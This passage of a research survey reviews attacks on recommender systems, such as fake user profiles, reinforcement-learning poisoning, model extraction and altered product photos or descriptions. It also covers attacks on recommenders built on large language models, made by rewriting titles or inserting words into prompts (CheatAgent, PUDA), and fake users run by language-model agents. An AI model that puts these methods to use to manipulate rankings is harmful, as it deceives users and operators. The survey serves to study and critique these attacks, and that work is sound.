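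In Qiao and colleagues' tests, which used lists of 50 items, DLDA had the best hit ratio for unpopular targets on all three datasets and against all five victim models, but the numbers are small. For LightGCN on MovieLens 100K, DLDA raised the hit ratio from 0.010 to 0.022, compared with 0.018 for the best competing attack, a difference of about four users.

### Language-model agents

An attacker without a copy of the ratings can't train any of these generators. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an alternative in which each fake user is an agent run by a large language model. The agent receives information from the recommender and decides how to interact with the items. The model's knowledge of how people behave, learned from text, replaces most of the data about the target site.

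Strategies written for each component of the agent specify the attack goal, so no gradient or surrogate model guides the agent's choices. The attack therefore requires little knowledge of the recommender, but the agent can only follow a plausible idea of what will promote the target item. The injected profiles still raised the item's ranking substantially.

### Ordinary accounts in an unusual crowd

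A common failure of GANs is mode collapse, where the generator produces nearly the same output every time. A discriminator that scores one profile at a time does little to prevent this, because each copy of a realistic profile looks realistic on its own. Templates help because each fake profile starts from a different real user. They also solve much of the problem of sparse data. A network rarely outputs exact zeros for thousands of unrated items, but a sample of a real user's items already has them. Sparse data can still make training difficult, and GOAT's generator struggled to converge on the Ciao dataset until Wu and colleagues gave it the profile length as an extra input.

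Some collapse is useful to an attacker. In the one-factor model, suppose half of the real users have a factor of 1 and half have a factor of −1. A fake user who clicks T and A gets a factor of 1/3, and one who clicks T and B gets −1/3. A representative group of fake users contains equal numbers of both, so their effects on T cancel exactly and nobody's recommendations change. To promote T to anyone, the attacker needs a group that leans to one side, which means the group can't be an accurate sample of the population, even though each account can look ordinary.

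Another drawback of realistic fillers is that a fake user who rates popular films highly also promotes those films, which then compete with the target for places on the list. Wu and colleagues attribute to this the fact that adding more fake users sometimes weakened an attack. In their tests, this happened 14 times with the bandwagon attack, which gives bestsellers top ratings, and once with GOAT.

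DLDA addresses collapse directly. During training, Qiao and colleagues add a loss that pushes the network's internal vectors $m_i$ for different users apart:

$$L_{\text{disp}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\Big[\exp\big(-\|m_i-m_j\|^2/\tau\big)\Big]$$

This loss is 0 if all the vectors are identical. With $\tau=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, it falls to −2 when every pair of vectors is a distance of 1 apart.

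The dispersive loss had little effect on the finished profiles. The variance of users' distances from the centre of the population was 0.345 for real users, 0.026 for fake users generated without the loss, and 0.029 for fake users generated with it. The fake users were also closer to the centre on average than the real users.

Removing the dispersive loss barely changed the hit ratio on the two MovieLens datasets. On Douban, removing it raised the hit ratio against LightGCN from 0.0029 to 0.0036, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the fake users clustering more tightly. That agrees with the one-factor model, but the increase amounts to only two of Douban's 2,848 users.

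## Learning an attack from the recommendations the system returns

Nearly all the attacks described so far start from a copy of the victim's ratings or clicks. An attacker who has no such copy and doesn't know the model can still open accounts and see what the site recommends to those accounts. Some researchers inject a few fake profiles, count how many of the watched accounts now see the target item, and use that count to adjust the next profiles. Others collect enough recommendations to train an imitation of the victim's model, and then attack the imitation.

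### Building a profile as a series of decisions

The scoring approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The usual framework is a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state is the list of items in the fake profile so far, and the action is the next item to add. Once the profile is complete, the attacker injects it and checks the recommendations given to a set of watched accounts ("spy users" or "pretend users"). The reward $R$ is the target's hit ratio over these accounts only, because the attacker can't see anyone else's recommendations. The agent receives no reward before the last step.

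The agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network that gives each possible next item a probability. Training moves its weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the item chosen in state $s_t$ and $b$ is the reward the attacker expected. If the reward beats the expectation, every choice that led to it becomes more likely. The derivative involves only the attacker's own network. The victim supplies the number $R$ and nothing else, so it can be any kind of model. (The zeroth-order gradient of Christakopoulou and Banerjee also needed only outputs, but from a copy of the recommender that they could retrain whenever they liked.)

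With 50 watched accounts, the reward has only 51 possible values. If lists have 20 places, a target that climbs from 5,000th place to 50th still earns zero, so the attacker sees no progress until the target reaches a list. An attacker who sees only the lists can't use the smooth losses that replace the hit ratio on a surrogate, because those losses require the scores behind the lists.

### PoisonRec and the size of the catalogue

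In *PoisonRec*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) trained such an agent against eight recommendation algorithms on four datasets. They report good results with very limited knowledge of the victim system. The agent's reward was the number of page views on the target item, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*. A seller can often read that number from the site's own statistics without needing watched accounts, but it also includes views from visitors who came from a search or an advertisement.

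Reinforcement learning is slow when there are thousands of possible actions, most of which the agent will never try. PoisonRec therefore arranges the items as the leaves of a binary tree, so that the agent chooses an item by making a series of left-or-right decisions. For a catalogue of 3,500 films, the agent makes 12 decisions instead of one choice among 3,500. A reward for choosing one film also makes the agent more likely to choose other films under the same branches, which helps if neighbouring films have similar effects.

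### CopyAttack: real profiles from another site

In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020), Fan, Ma and colleagues let the agent choose among complete profiles instead of items. Their attacker has no data from the victim but has the ratings from a similar site with many of the same films. They copied profiles from Flixster to attack a recommender trained on MovieLens 10M, and from Netflix to attack one trained on MovieLens 20M. The agent can choose only source users who rated the target film.

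The agent finds a profile by moving down a tree that groups similar users together. A small policy network at each branching point selects the next branch. With three levels, a choice among Flixster's 93,702 users becomes three choices among about 46 branches. Another network then sets how much of the profile to keep, from 10% to 100%, in a window around the target. If the target is fifth in a list of ten films and the network selects 50%, the fake user gets films three to seven.

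The victim was PinSage, a graph model that computes the vectors of users and items from their neighbours in the click graph. During training, it learns how to combine the neighbours' vectors, so it can later take in a new user without retraining. Models with this property are called inductive. Fan and colleagues froze the model after training, so the injected profiles changed its input but not its learned parameters. They describe the attack as data poisoning, but in these experiments it acts at test time.

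This works so well for obscure items because fake users can easily outnumber the real ones. As a simplified example, suppose the model represents an item by the average of its users' factors, and the target has nine real users whose factors average −0.2. Adding 30 fake users with a factor of 1 raises the item's factor to (9 × −0.2 + 30)/39, or about 0.72. All 50 target films in the experiment had fewer than ten interactions.

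The attacker could inject up to 30 profiles and checked 50 watched accounts after every three, for ten rounds of feedback. On MovieLens 10M, the attack raised the targets' HR@20 from 0.038 to 0.260, while randomly chosen profiles that contained the target and were cut to 70% of their length reached 0.177. On MovieLens 20M, the full attack reached 0.270 and the best random baseline 0.102. Without cutting the profiles, HR@20 on MovieLens 10M was only 0.086.

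Profiles copied from Flixster would stand out on the victim's site, even if they looked normal on Flixster, although Fan and colleagues argue that copied profiles look real because real users made them. Few ordinary people have rated an obscure film, so requiring each profile to contain the target selects extremely active users. The profiles injected into MovieLens 10M averaged 695 films each, compared with 23 for the average user in the data. Thirty of them make up 0.16% of the users but add almost 5% to the interactions.

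### KGAttack: choosing items by their attributes

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, replaced the second site's ratings with public facts about the items. They store these in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "James Cameron directed *Avatar*". Two films with the same director, actor or genre are two steps apart in it. The attack, KGAttack, builds a profile as follows:

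1. Start with the target item.
2. Pick an "anchor" from the items already in the profile. A policy network usually makes the choice, but sometimes the attack simply uses the target.
3. Collect items within two steps of the anchor in the knowledge graph, up to 200 for MovieLens 1M and 50 for the other datasets.
4. Let a second policy network pick one of these, add it, and return to step 2 until the profile is complete.

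The main victim was again a frozen PinSage. The attacker had 75 fake profiles of at most 16 items each. After every three profiles, it checked the recommendations to 50 accounts it watched, which gave it 25 rounds of feedback. The table gives the HR@20 of both attacks on PinSage. The column for simple rules shows the best attack that clicks the target item and picks the other items without learning.

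| Attack and dataset | No attack | Best simple rule | PoisonRec | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyAttack, MovieLens 10M | 0.038 | 0.177 | not tested | 0.260 |
| CopyAttack, MovieLens 20M | 0.046 | 0.102 | not tested | 0.270 |
| KGAttack, MovieLens 1M | 0.000 | 0.464 | 0.610 | 0.672 |
| KGAttack, Book-Crossing | 0.191 | 0.862 | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| KGAttack, Last.fm | 0.193 | 0.282 | 0.442 | 0.452 |

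KGAttack clearly beats PoisonRec on MovieLens 1M but only barely on the other two datasets. The test meant to isolate the value of restricting the candidates doesn't help explain this difference. Chen and colleagues report the same scores, to three decimals on all three datasets, for KGAttack without the restriction and for a version of PoisonRec with one. These scores almost certainly don't come from two separate experiments.

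The hit ratios overstate how visible the target becomes, because both teams saved time by ranking it against 100 randomly drawn items instead of the whole catalogue. A target placed at random among these would make the top 20 about 20% of the time, which is also the unattacked model's rate on Book-Crossing and Last.fm. CopyAttack's 0.260 is therefore only a little better than random placement. KGAttack's 0.672 on MovieLens 1M is about what a film ranked 630th out of 3,532 would score. Such a film has risen a long way from the bottom, but it would still not appear in a user's list of 20.

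The same shortcut makes the attack easier to learn, because the watched accounts' recommendations were also chosen from the 100 random items. A real site recommends the top items from its whole catalogue, and there the attack would probably have received no reward for most of these targets.

An agent may not learn much from 25 rewards. In KGAttack, the three profiles of each round share one reward. Suppose the policy picks filler A or B with equal probability, and two of the three profiles contain A. Five of the 50 watched accounts now see the target, where the attacker expected three, so $R-b$ is 0.04. With a step size of 1, the formula raises the probability of choosing A from 50% to 50.5%, even though the profile with B may have caused the increase. A larger step size changes the policy faster, but relies on the same limited evidence. On MovieLens 1M, random fillers had already raised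 the hit ratio from 0 to 0.464, so most of the effect came from clicking the target rather than from the choice of fillers.

### Making everyone's recommendations worse

An attacker who wants to damage the whole service has no target item to look for in the watched accounts' lists, and can't measure the accuracy of the recommendations without knowing what people like. *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the share of very unpopular items in those lists. In the paper's tests, this share fell as a recommender trained and became more accurate. A high share is therefore a plausible sign of bad recommendations, but not a reliable one, since an agent could fill lists with obscure items that some users enjoy.

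MultiAttack targets social recommenders, which also use the links between friends. The attacker knows who is connected to whom and how popular each item is, both of which many sites display. In preliminary tests with ten fake users, clicks on the least popular items did the most damage, while clicks on the most popular ones could improve the recommendations. Fake users also did more harm when they befriended people from different communities.

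MultiAttack uses three agents that share a reward. Two of them each pick a different community and a person in it to befriend. The third chooses items from the least popular 10%. A single critic network takes all three agents' observations as input and estimates the expected reward, so that the agents learn to work together. The attack assumes that fake users can befriend anyone, which is true where users can follow each other freely but not where the other person has to agree.

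The attacker checked 50 watched accounts after every two injections. On Last.fm, the budget of 2% of real users allows about 38 fake accounts and 19 rounds of feedback. Wang and colleagues measured the damage by NDCG@10, which resembles the hit ratio but gives more credit for items near the top of the list. They tested a frozen inductive model (GraphSAGE) and two models retrained on the poisoned data.

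| Victim | Dataset | After injection | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Last.fm | Frozen | 0.157 | 0.118 | −24% |
| GraphSAGE | Ciao | Frozen | 0.124 | 0.106 | −14% |
| GraphSAGE | Epinions | Frozen | 0.195 | 0.154 | −21% |
| SocialLGN | Last.fm | Retrained | 0.253 | 0.244 | −4% |
| SocialLGN | Ciao | Retrained | 0.033 | 0.030 | −9% |
| SBPR | Last.fm | Retrained | 0.200 | 0.194 | −3% |

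On Last.fm the attack did about six times as much damage to the frozen model as to SocialLGN, and almost eight times as much as to SBPR. Retraining should account for some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the models differ in other ways. A frozen model learned its weights on a graph without fake users and doesn't update them when the graph changes. Retraining fits the model again to the real users' clicks, which still far outnumber the fake ones.

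The learned friendships seem to matter more than the learned choice of items, at least on Last.fm, where agents that chose only the friends and used random items lowered the frozen model's score to 0.126. On Epinions, the same version (0.181) did less damage than a completely random attack (0.168), while the full method (0.154) did more.

KGAttack also has results for two recommenders that were retrained after the attack, NeuMF and KGCN. KGCN itself uses the knowledge graph. KGAttack beat nearly all the other attacks on both, and attacks that used the knowledge graph gained the most on KGCN. These results are better evidence that such an agent can poison training data than the main results on PinSage, which don't involve training.

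### How soon the reward arrives

All these attacks depend on the system responding soon to new profiles, and on the agent seeing the response often enough to learn from it. An inductive model in regular use may well meet both conditions if the operator keeps feeding it the latest clicks. Fan and colleagues chose PinSage partly because companies have used it. A matrix factorisation model does not respond to new profiles until the operator retrains it. If that happens once a week, KGAttack's 25 rounds take almost six months, during which real users and the catalogue also change.

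Retraining also adds noise, which is why Huang and colleagues averaged their NeuMF results over 30 trainings. An attacker on a live site gets one training per reward and can't tell whether a batch of profiles succeeded because it was good or because of chance. The attacker also can't start again, because profiles from the agent's early, ineffective attempts stay in the data unless someone removes them.

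CopyAttack's budget of 30 profiles doesn't include the 50 other accounts it needs to observe the profiles' effect. To be informative, the watched accounts need histories like those of real people. Chen and colleagues used 50 real users from the dataset, whose recommendations an outsider could not see. Attackers would have to build such histories for accounts of their own, which is the same work as building convincing fake profiles.

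Lin and colleagues, who developed Leg-UP, consider this kind of feedback impractical for most recommenders. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) shared this concern in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*. They still used reinforcement learning, but trained their agent, LOKI, on a simulator instead of the live system. The simulator is a set of recommenders that the attacker runs locally, and the attacker then injects the finished profiles into the real system. Retraining the simulator after each attempt would be slow, so LOKI estimates the effect of new profiles with an influence function. In tests on four recommendation models, LOKI promoted the targets better than existing attacks did.

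Using a simulator gives up the main advantage of learning from outputs, because the simulator needs data. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) object that LOKI assumes access to the complete interaction data and that its influence function requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for deep networks. An attacker who has the data could also train a surrogate and use its exact gradients, which carry far more information than a single reward.

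### Training an imitation of the victim

An attacker without data can instead train the surrogate on the system's recommendations, which is called model extraction. Yue and colleagues applied it to sequential recommenders, which read a user's history in order and predict the next item. Their attacker knows the catalogue and the type of model, can submit any history, and gets back a ranked list of 100 items.

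The attacker first needs histories to submit. Random histories are easy to make but don't reflect how real users behave. Yue and colleagues instead generated training data from the victim's own recommendations. They submitted one random item, picked an item from the returned list, added it to the history, submitted the longer history, and repeated the process. Because the victim has learned what people tend to choose next, the resulting histories resemble those of real users.

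The victim returns an order but no scores, so the imitation has to learn from ranks. Let $s_i$ be the imitation's score for the item that the victim ranked $i$-th, and $n_i$ its score for a randomly drawn item. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\;s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\;n_i-s_i+\lambda_2)$$

The first part penalises the imitation unless it scores each listed item at least $\lambda_1$ above the next. With $\lambda_1=0.75$, the setting for MovieLens 1M, scores of 2.0 and 1.5 for neighbouring items give a penalty of 0.25. The second part applies the same kind of penalty to listed items compared with random ones.

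Averaged over three datasets and three kinds of model, the imitation's top ten shared 57% of its items with the victim's with 5,000 histories, compared with 45% when the histories were random. Agreement was highest on dense data, reaching 75% on MovieLens 1M, and lowest on a sparse set of Amazon beauty products, where it fell to 29% for one model.

Yue and colleagues count a whole history as one query in their budget of 5,000, although the attacker collects a new list after each item. Their histories had 200 items on MovieLens 1M and 50 on the other datasets, so the attacker requests about a million lists on MovieLens 1M and about 250,000 on each of the others. If the site has no interface that accepts invented histories, each history also needs its own account. The reinforcement-learning attacks need far fewer lists. KGAttack checks 50 accounts 25 times, which comes to 1,250 lists. However,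 extraction doesn't depend on when the victim retrains, because it needs no response to injected data.

Later work has kept to this approach. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) built a surrogate for collaborative recommenders that estimates which items the victim treats as close to each other, and transferred attacks from it to the victim. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) cites two successors to the 2021 method: LLM4MEA, which uses a large language model for data-free extraction, and a few-shot attack by Zhang and Liu.

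Yue and colleagues then used their imitation models to poison the victims' training data and retrained the victims on it. The fake users, numbering 1% of the real users, alternate between a target and items that the imitation model scores as unlikely to appear with it, so that the retrained model learns to recommend the target after almost anything. The table gives the results for SASRec, a transformer-based recommender, with groups of moderately popular items as targets. Yue and colleagues also ranked each target against only 100 random items, so a random ranking would give an NDCG@10 of about 0.045.

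| Dataset | Shared items in top ten | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 66% | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| Steam (games) | 70% | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Amazon Beauty | 36% | 0.030 | 0.309 |

The attack was by far the most effective on the beauty dataset, where the imitation was the least faithful. The number of real clicks that the fake ones had to outweigh is a likelier explanation for its success than the quality of the imitation. The average beauty product had about seven real clicks, while the average film or game had around 300. The imitation decides only which items accompany the target, and the alternating pattern would train the victim model to predict the target often even if an attacker chose those items badly.

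## Altering the images, text or histories a trained recommender reads

All the attacks described so far need fake accounts that click or rate items. Against some recommenders, a seller can get a similar effect by changing a product's photo or description. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* that shops with millions of products can't easily photograph them all, so many use pictures from their sellers. If the recommender computes scores from those pictures, a new picture can change the product's position in users' recommendation lists without retraining.

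### From pixels to a score

Most recommenders that use photos rely on a public image classifier. They run each photo through it and keep the numbers from its second-to-last layer, called the feature vector. VBPR, which Ruining He and Julian McAuley introduced in 2016, adds this information to matrix factorisation. Leaving out constants that don't affect the ranking, it gives item $i$ with photo $X_i$ the score

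$$s_{ui}=\beta_i+p_u^\top q_i+\theta_u^\top E\,\Phi(X_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the item's general appeal, $\Phi$ is the classifier, $E$ is a learned matrix that shortens the feature vector, and $\theta_u$ describes the user's visual taste. For a new product that nobody has clicked, the first two terms carry little information, so the photo largely determines the score.

The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the photo that solves

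$$\max_\delta\;\sum_u s_{ui}(X_i+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The constraint means no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Someone who has the model can use backpropagation to find how the score responds to each colour value, move each value a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. The steps can be tiny because a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If changing one value by a single brightness level adds 0.00001 to the score, changing all of them adds about 1.5.

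In VBPR, summing the scores over all users is the same as scoring the photo for one user whose taste is the sum of everyone's $\theta_u$. Opposite tastes cancel, as they did in the one-factor model, so the photo that maximizes the summed score can lower the product's score for a large minority of users.

### Estimating the gradient from uploads

An outsider doesn't have the recommender, but Cohen and colleagues saw that half of the gradient doesn't require it. With $f=\Phi(X)$ for the feature vector, the chain rule gives

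$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial X}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial X}$$

An attacker who knows which public classifier the site uses can compute the second factor on their own computer. They then have to estimate only the first, which consists of 2,048 numbers for the classifier in these experiments.

To do so, the attacker makes random variations of the photo, all nearly identical to the original, uploads them in turn and records each one's score. Each upload gives a linear equation, $\Delta f\cdot g=\Delta s$, where $\Delta f$ is the known change in the feature vector, $\Delta s$ is the observed change in the score, and $g$ is the unknown gradient. Solving for $g$ exactly takes 2,048 uploads per step. Cohen and colleagues used 32 and chose the shortest $g$ that fits the equations. Like the five directions in Christakopoulou and Banerjee's attack, this recovers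 only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions tried. The attack failed when it used all 2,048 uploads, apparently because the solution fitted one random set of variations too closely.

If the site shows rankings instead of scores, the attacker uses the product's rank in place of its score. Each step uses only the signs of the gradient, so any quantity roughly proportional to the score works. But the attacker has to see the product's rank among hundreds of thousands of others, where even a tiny change in score moves it past some of them. Another version needs only the top 1% of the ranking, and the attacker brings the product into that range by adding an item to a mock account's history.

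Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon data for clothing (127,055 users and 455,412 items) and electronics (176,607 users and 224,852 items). They drew 100 random user-item pairs and altered each item's photo in 20 steps, which took 640 uploads. The attacker knew the user's history and had copied it into a mock account to observe the recommendations. The table gives the share of the 100 pairs in which the item reached the user's top 20 on VBPR.

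| What the attacker sees | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The entire model | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Predicted scores | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Complete ranking | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Almost none of these items would have been in the top 20 before, so the attack changed the rankings greatly. It worked even for electronics, where using photos had improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2%. Cohen and colleagues don't explain why the attack worked better there when the attacker saw less of the ranking.

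A seller would gain much less than the table suggests, because each photo was optimised for one person. When Cohen and colleagues tried to reach the general public by optimising for random mock accounts in turn, each step lowered the score for many of the others. They did better by sorting 200 mock accounts by their score for the product and always optimising for the one a quarter of the way down. With only the top 1% of the ranking visible, the product then reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of users, or around 2,000 people in the clothing data.

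Simply replacing a product's photo with that of the most popular product in the same category moved the product up by thousands of places on average, but the hit ratio stayed close to zero.

The number of uploads is a serious obstacle because the site has to process each photo and refresh its recommendations before the attacker can upload the next. If the site does this once a day, 640 uploads take almost two years.

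### Photos of new products

A site could also stop sellers from replacing a photo once a product has attracted clicks. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, therefore studied products that nobody has clicked yet, for which the seller needs to upload only one photo. They compared three ways of making it:

- An insider who has every user's vector solves the perturbation problem directly.
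- A seller with access to the image network picks a popular product, the "hook", and alters their own photo until its feature vector is close to the hook's.
- A seller who knows nothing about the model edits the hook into the picture, for instance by showing a pair of shoes next to well-known jeans.

Liu and Larson used data on men's clothing from Amazon and on second-hand fashion from Tradesy, with about 34,000 users each. For every user, an ordinary recommender first selected 1,000 candidates. They then added one test item and one new product, and a visual model ranked all 1,002. One such model, AlexRank, ranks items by how much they look like the user's past choices. Another, DVBPR, trains its own image network instead of using a public one. The perturbations could change colour values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which can be visible. The table gives HR@5, averaged over 1,000 new products.

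| Photo | Amazon: AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR | Tradesy: AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| Insider | 0.8296 | 0.2678 | 0.7211 | 0.9399 | 0.0783 | 0.2711 |
| Altered to match the hook | 0.0036 | 0.0150 | 0.0646 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0384 |
| Hook edited in | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.0181 | 0.0000 | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |

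Liu and Larson acknowledge that the insider results are an upper bound. Matching the hook worked best on DVBPR, but an outsider can't download DVBPR's image network because the operator trains it. On VBPR, whose image network is public, the hit ratio was 0.0150 on Amazon and 0.0048 on Tradesy, compared with 0.0050 for a product placed at random among 1,002.

The edited photo is perhaps the most worrying for an operator, because it contains no hidden perturbation to detect. On DVBPR with the Amazon data, it put the average new product on the top-five lists of about 580 more users, but on Tradesy it lowered the same model's hit ratio.

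Liu and Larson also report the prediction shift, the average change in score, which sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the hit ratio. On VBPR with the Tradesy data, the insider's photos lowered the average score by 0.79 but raised the hit ratio from 0.0022 to 0.0783. The lower average is odd, since the insider was maximising the sum of the scores. On DVBPR with the same data, the edited photos raised the average score by 1.19 but halved the hit ratio.

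How visible the change has to be to work depends on the model. In a test on 100 Amazon products, reducing the limit on the change from 32 levels to 4 lowered the insider's hit ratio from 0.36 to 0.29 on VBPR and from 0.70 to 0.005 on DVBPR.

An older approach, TAaMR, alters a photo so that the image classifier assigns it to a popular category. Such an attack can't directly change an item's ranking, according to *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023). In Liu and Larson's tests, it changed HR@5 by between −0.0014 and +0.0183. The largest gain was on VBPR with the Tradesy data, where matching the hook, a popular product, had added only 0.0026, so targeting a category can sometimes work better.

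### Changes that only the operator can make

Some research on robustness adds noise to the feature vectors or to the recommender's learned user and item vectors, instead of to the photo. Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which adversarial noise of this kind made matrix factorisation worse. Sellers can't add such noise because these vectors exist only inside the operator's system. They also can't freely choose the feature vector of their own photo. Cohen and colleagues point out that every pixel affects all 2,048 features, so finding photos that change one feature at a time is impractical.

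Noise added inside the model is mainly used for adversarial training. AMR, a version of VBPR trained this way, was designed to improve recommendations in general. An operator can't use a model's tolerance of such noise to judge what a seller could achieve by altering a photo.

### Rewritten product descriptions

Many recommenders also convert a product's description into a vector. In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024) consider a seller who can edit the descriptions of their own products but not the photos, the prices or anyone else's text. The recommender is already trained, and the seller adds no fake users.

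Their main method trains a small language model in two phases. The model first learns from product descriptions in the same catalogue, which anyone can collect from the site. It then continues training with an extra loss

$$\sum_u\sum_i\max\big(s_u^{\max}-s_{ui}+\lambda,\;0\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the seller's products and $s_u^{\max}$ is the highest score user $u$ gives to any item. The loss reaches zero once the product beats that score by the margin $\lambda$, so training doesn't waste effort on users who already have it at the top.

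An attacker who doesn't have the recommender model computes this loss on a surrogate model. Oh and colleagues assume that this attacker sees only ranks, but their formula for training the surrogate uses predicted scores, which sites rarely show.

The loss also measures only how the recommender scores vectors that the language model makes from existing descriptions. The language model writes the new descriptions after training, and a different model converts them into vectors for the recommender, so only an experiment can show whether the training carries over to the new descriptions.

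The table gives results for Amazon books. The last three columns are the share of all top-20 places that the seller's books occupy.

| Recommender | Average rank: original text | Model known | Model unknown | Share of places: original text | Model known | Model unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 543 | 366 | 385 | 10.9% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| UniSRec | 552 | 395 | 457 | 8.8% | 18.0% | 14.7% |
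| FDSA | 550 | 515 | 540 | 9.7% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| AMR | 549 | 497 | 529 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.2% |

On HybridMF, the attack increased the number of the seller's books in the top 20 that users would see from about two to eleven. On AMR, the books rose by 52 ranks on average, but their number in the top 20 didn't increase.

These shares would be lower on a real site. Oh and colleagues targeted 1% of the items, about 100 of 10,000 books. In a ranking of the whole catalogue, 100 random books would have an average rank near 5,000 and take about 1% of the places. The figures before the attack fit a much shorter list of the 100 targets and about 1,000 other books.

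Good writing alone did not have the same effect. When Oh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite the descriptions without any examples, the books' average rank on HybridMF worsened from 543 to 579. Giving a larger language model a few of the small model's rewrites to imitate produced more fluent text but usually a weaker attack. Five people also picked the most realistic of three versions of a description. They chose the small model's version 32 times out of 100, GPT-2's 9 times, and presumably the original in most of the other cases. Some of the rewritten descriptions contained false information, which buyers could notice.

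### Titles in a language model's prompt

A recommender built on a large language model can read a user's history as text. Its prompt typically contains an instruction, the titles of items the user liked and the title of a candidate item. The model then predicts whether the user will like the candidate. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) altered the candidate's title, which the seller controls.

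The attacks on titles used standard methods for attacking text classifiers. The attacker tries replacing words with similar ones, or adding misspellings or punctuation, and keeps changes that raise the predicted preference without altering the meaning too much. The attacker needs the model's numerical output after each trial, but not its parameters. The most effective method changed three or four words per title and took 84 to 104 queries.

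Zhang and colleagues could measure a change in ranking on only one of their four victim models, RecFormer, because the others could not rank a whole catalogue. The share of users with the target product in their top 50 rose from 0.46% to 2.84% for Amazon beauty products and from 0.28% to 1.55% for sports products. These are five- to sixfold increases, but at least 97% of users still did not have the product in their top 50.

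The only result reported for the other three models, P5, TALLRec and CoLLM, is the average predicted preference. In one test on P5, this rose from 0.429 to 0.451 for sports products. That increase might have moved the products up many recommendation lists or none, depending on how close the competing products' scores were.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on RecFormer, adding words of praise to titles lowered exposure by about 15% on two datasets and made no difference on the third. These results don't support their conclusion that even the simplest title changes can increase exposure somewhat. Fake users had little effect on RecFormer. In a separate comparison on sports products, the fake-user attack Leg-UP raised exposure from 0.29% to 0.30%, while changing titles raised it to 1.07%.

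An outsider usually can't see the instruction in the prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, assume that both the instruction and the model are secret. Their attacker can observe part of the site's interaction data, make a limited number of queries, edit the target's text and open a few fake accounts. The attack, PUDA, has four steps:

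1. A language model looks at examples of users' histories and next choices, and proposes instructions that could link them.
2. The attacker tests the instructions on a surrogate, combines and varies the best ones, and repeats this until the results stop improving.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on the observed data and on slightly altered histories, using the victim's own recommendations as the answers for the altered ones.
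4. A language model rewrites the target's title in the style of popular titles while staying close to its meaning, and the surrogate helps generate histories for the fake accounts.

The second step favours instructions that help the surrogate predict what users really chose next, so it may find a good instruction that differs from the operator's. The attack uses the victim's behaviour only through the answers in the third step. Zhao and colleagues report that PUDA increased the exposure of unpopular items more than competing attacks did, but PUDA also adds fake users, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of altering text.

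### Other people's histories

*CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters the rest of the prompt. It inserts up to three words into the instruction, or up to three items into the user's history, to make the recommendations worse rather than to promote a particular item.

The attacker first hides each word or item in turn to find where the victim model's prediction is most sensitive. A language model then suggests insertions for those positions. The attacker tries them on the victim and uses the results to adjust a short learned prefix that steers the language model's next suggestions. The language model is left unchanged. Finding a starting prefix for P5 takes 100 trial insertions per position, or 300 for the three positions, and the attacker repeats the search for each prompt.

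P5 is sensitive to small changes in its input. On MovieLens 1M, the attack lowered the share of users whose real next film was among P5's top ten recommendations from 30.6% to 11.3%, while three random words lowered it only to 28.0%. On data from the shopping site Taobao, the attack lowered the equivalent share from 17.0% to 12.3%.

It is much less clear who could carry out such an attack. The operator writes the instruction, and a user's history records what that user did while logged in. A seller can't change either without breaking into the operator's system or the user's account. Tang and colleagues raised this objection to test-time attacks. The attacker in *CheatAgent* also needs the model's output probabilities, and measures success against the item the user actually chose next, which nobody knows when the site makes its recommendation.

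A seller can indirectly change other people's histories by retitling a product if the recommender writes each history as a list of current titles. The new title then appears in the prompt for everyone who has bought the product. Zhang and colleagues optimised titles only for when the product is a candidate for recommendation, so their results don't measure this effect.

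## How well attacks transfer between model families

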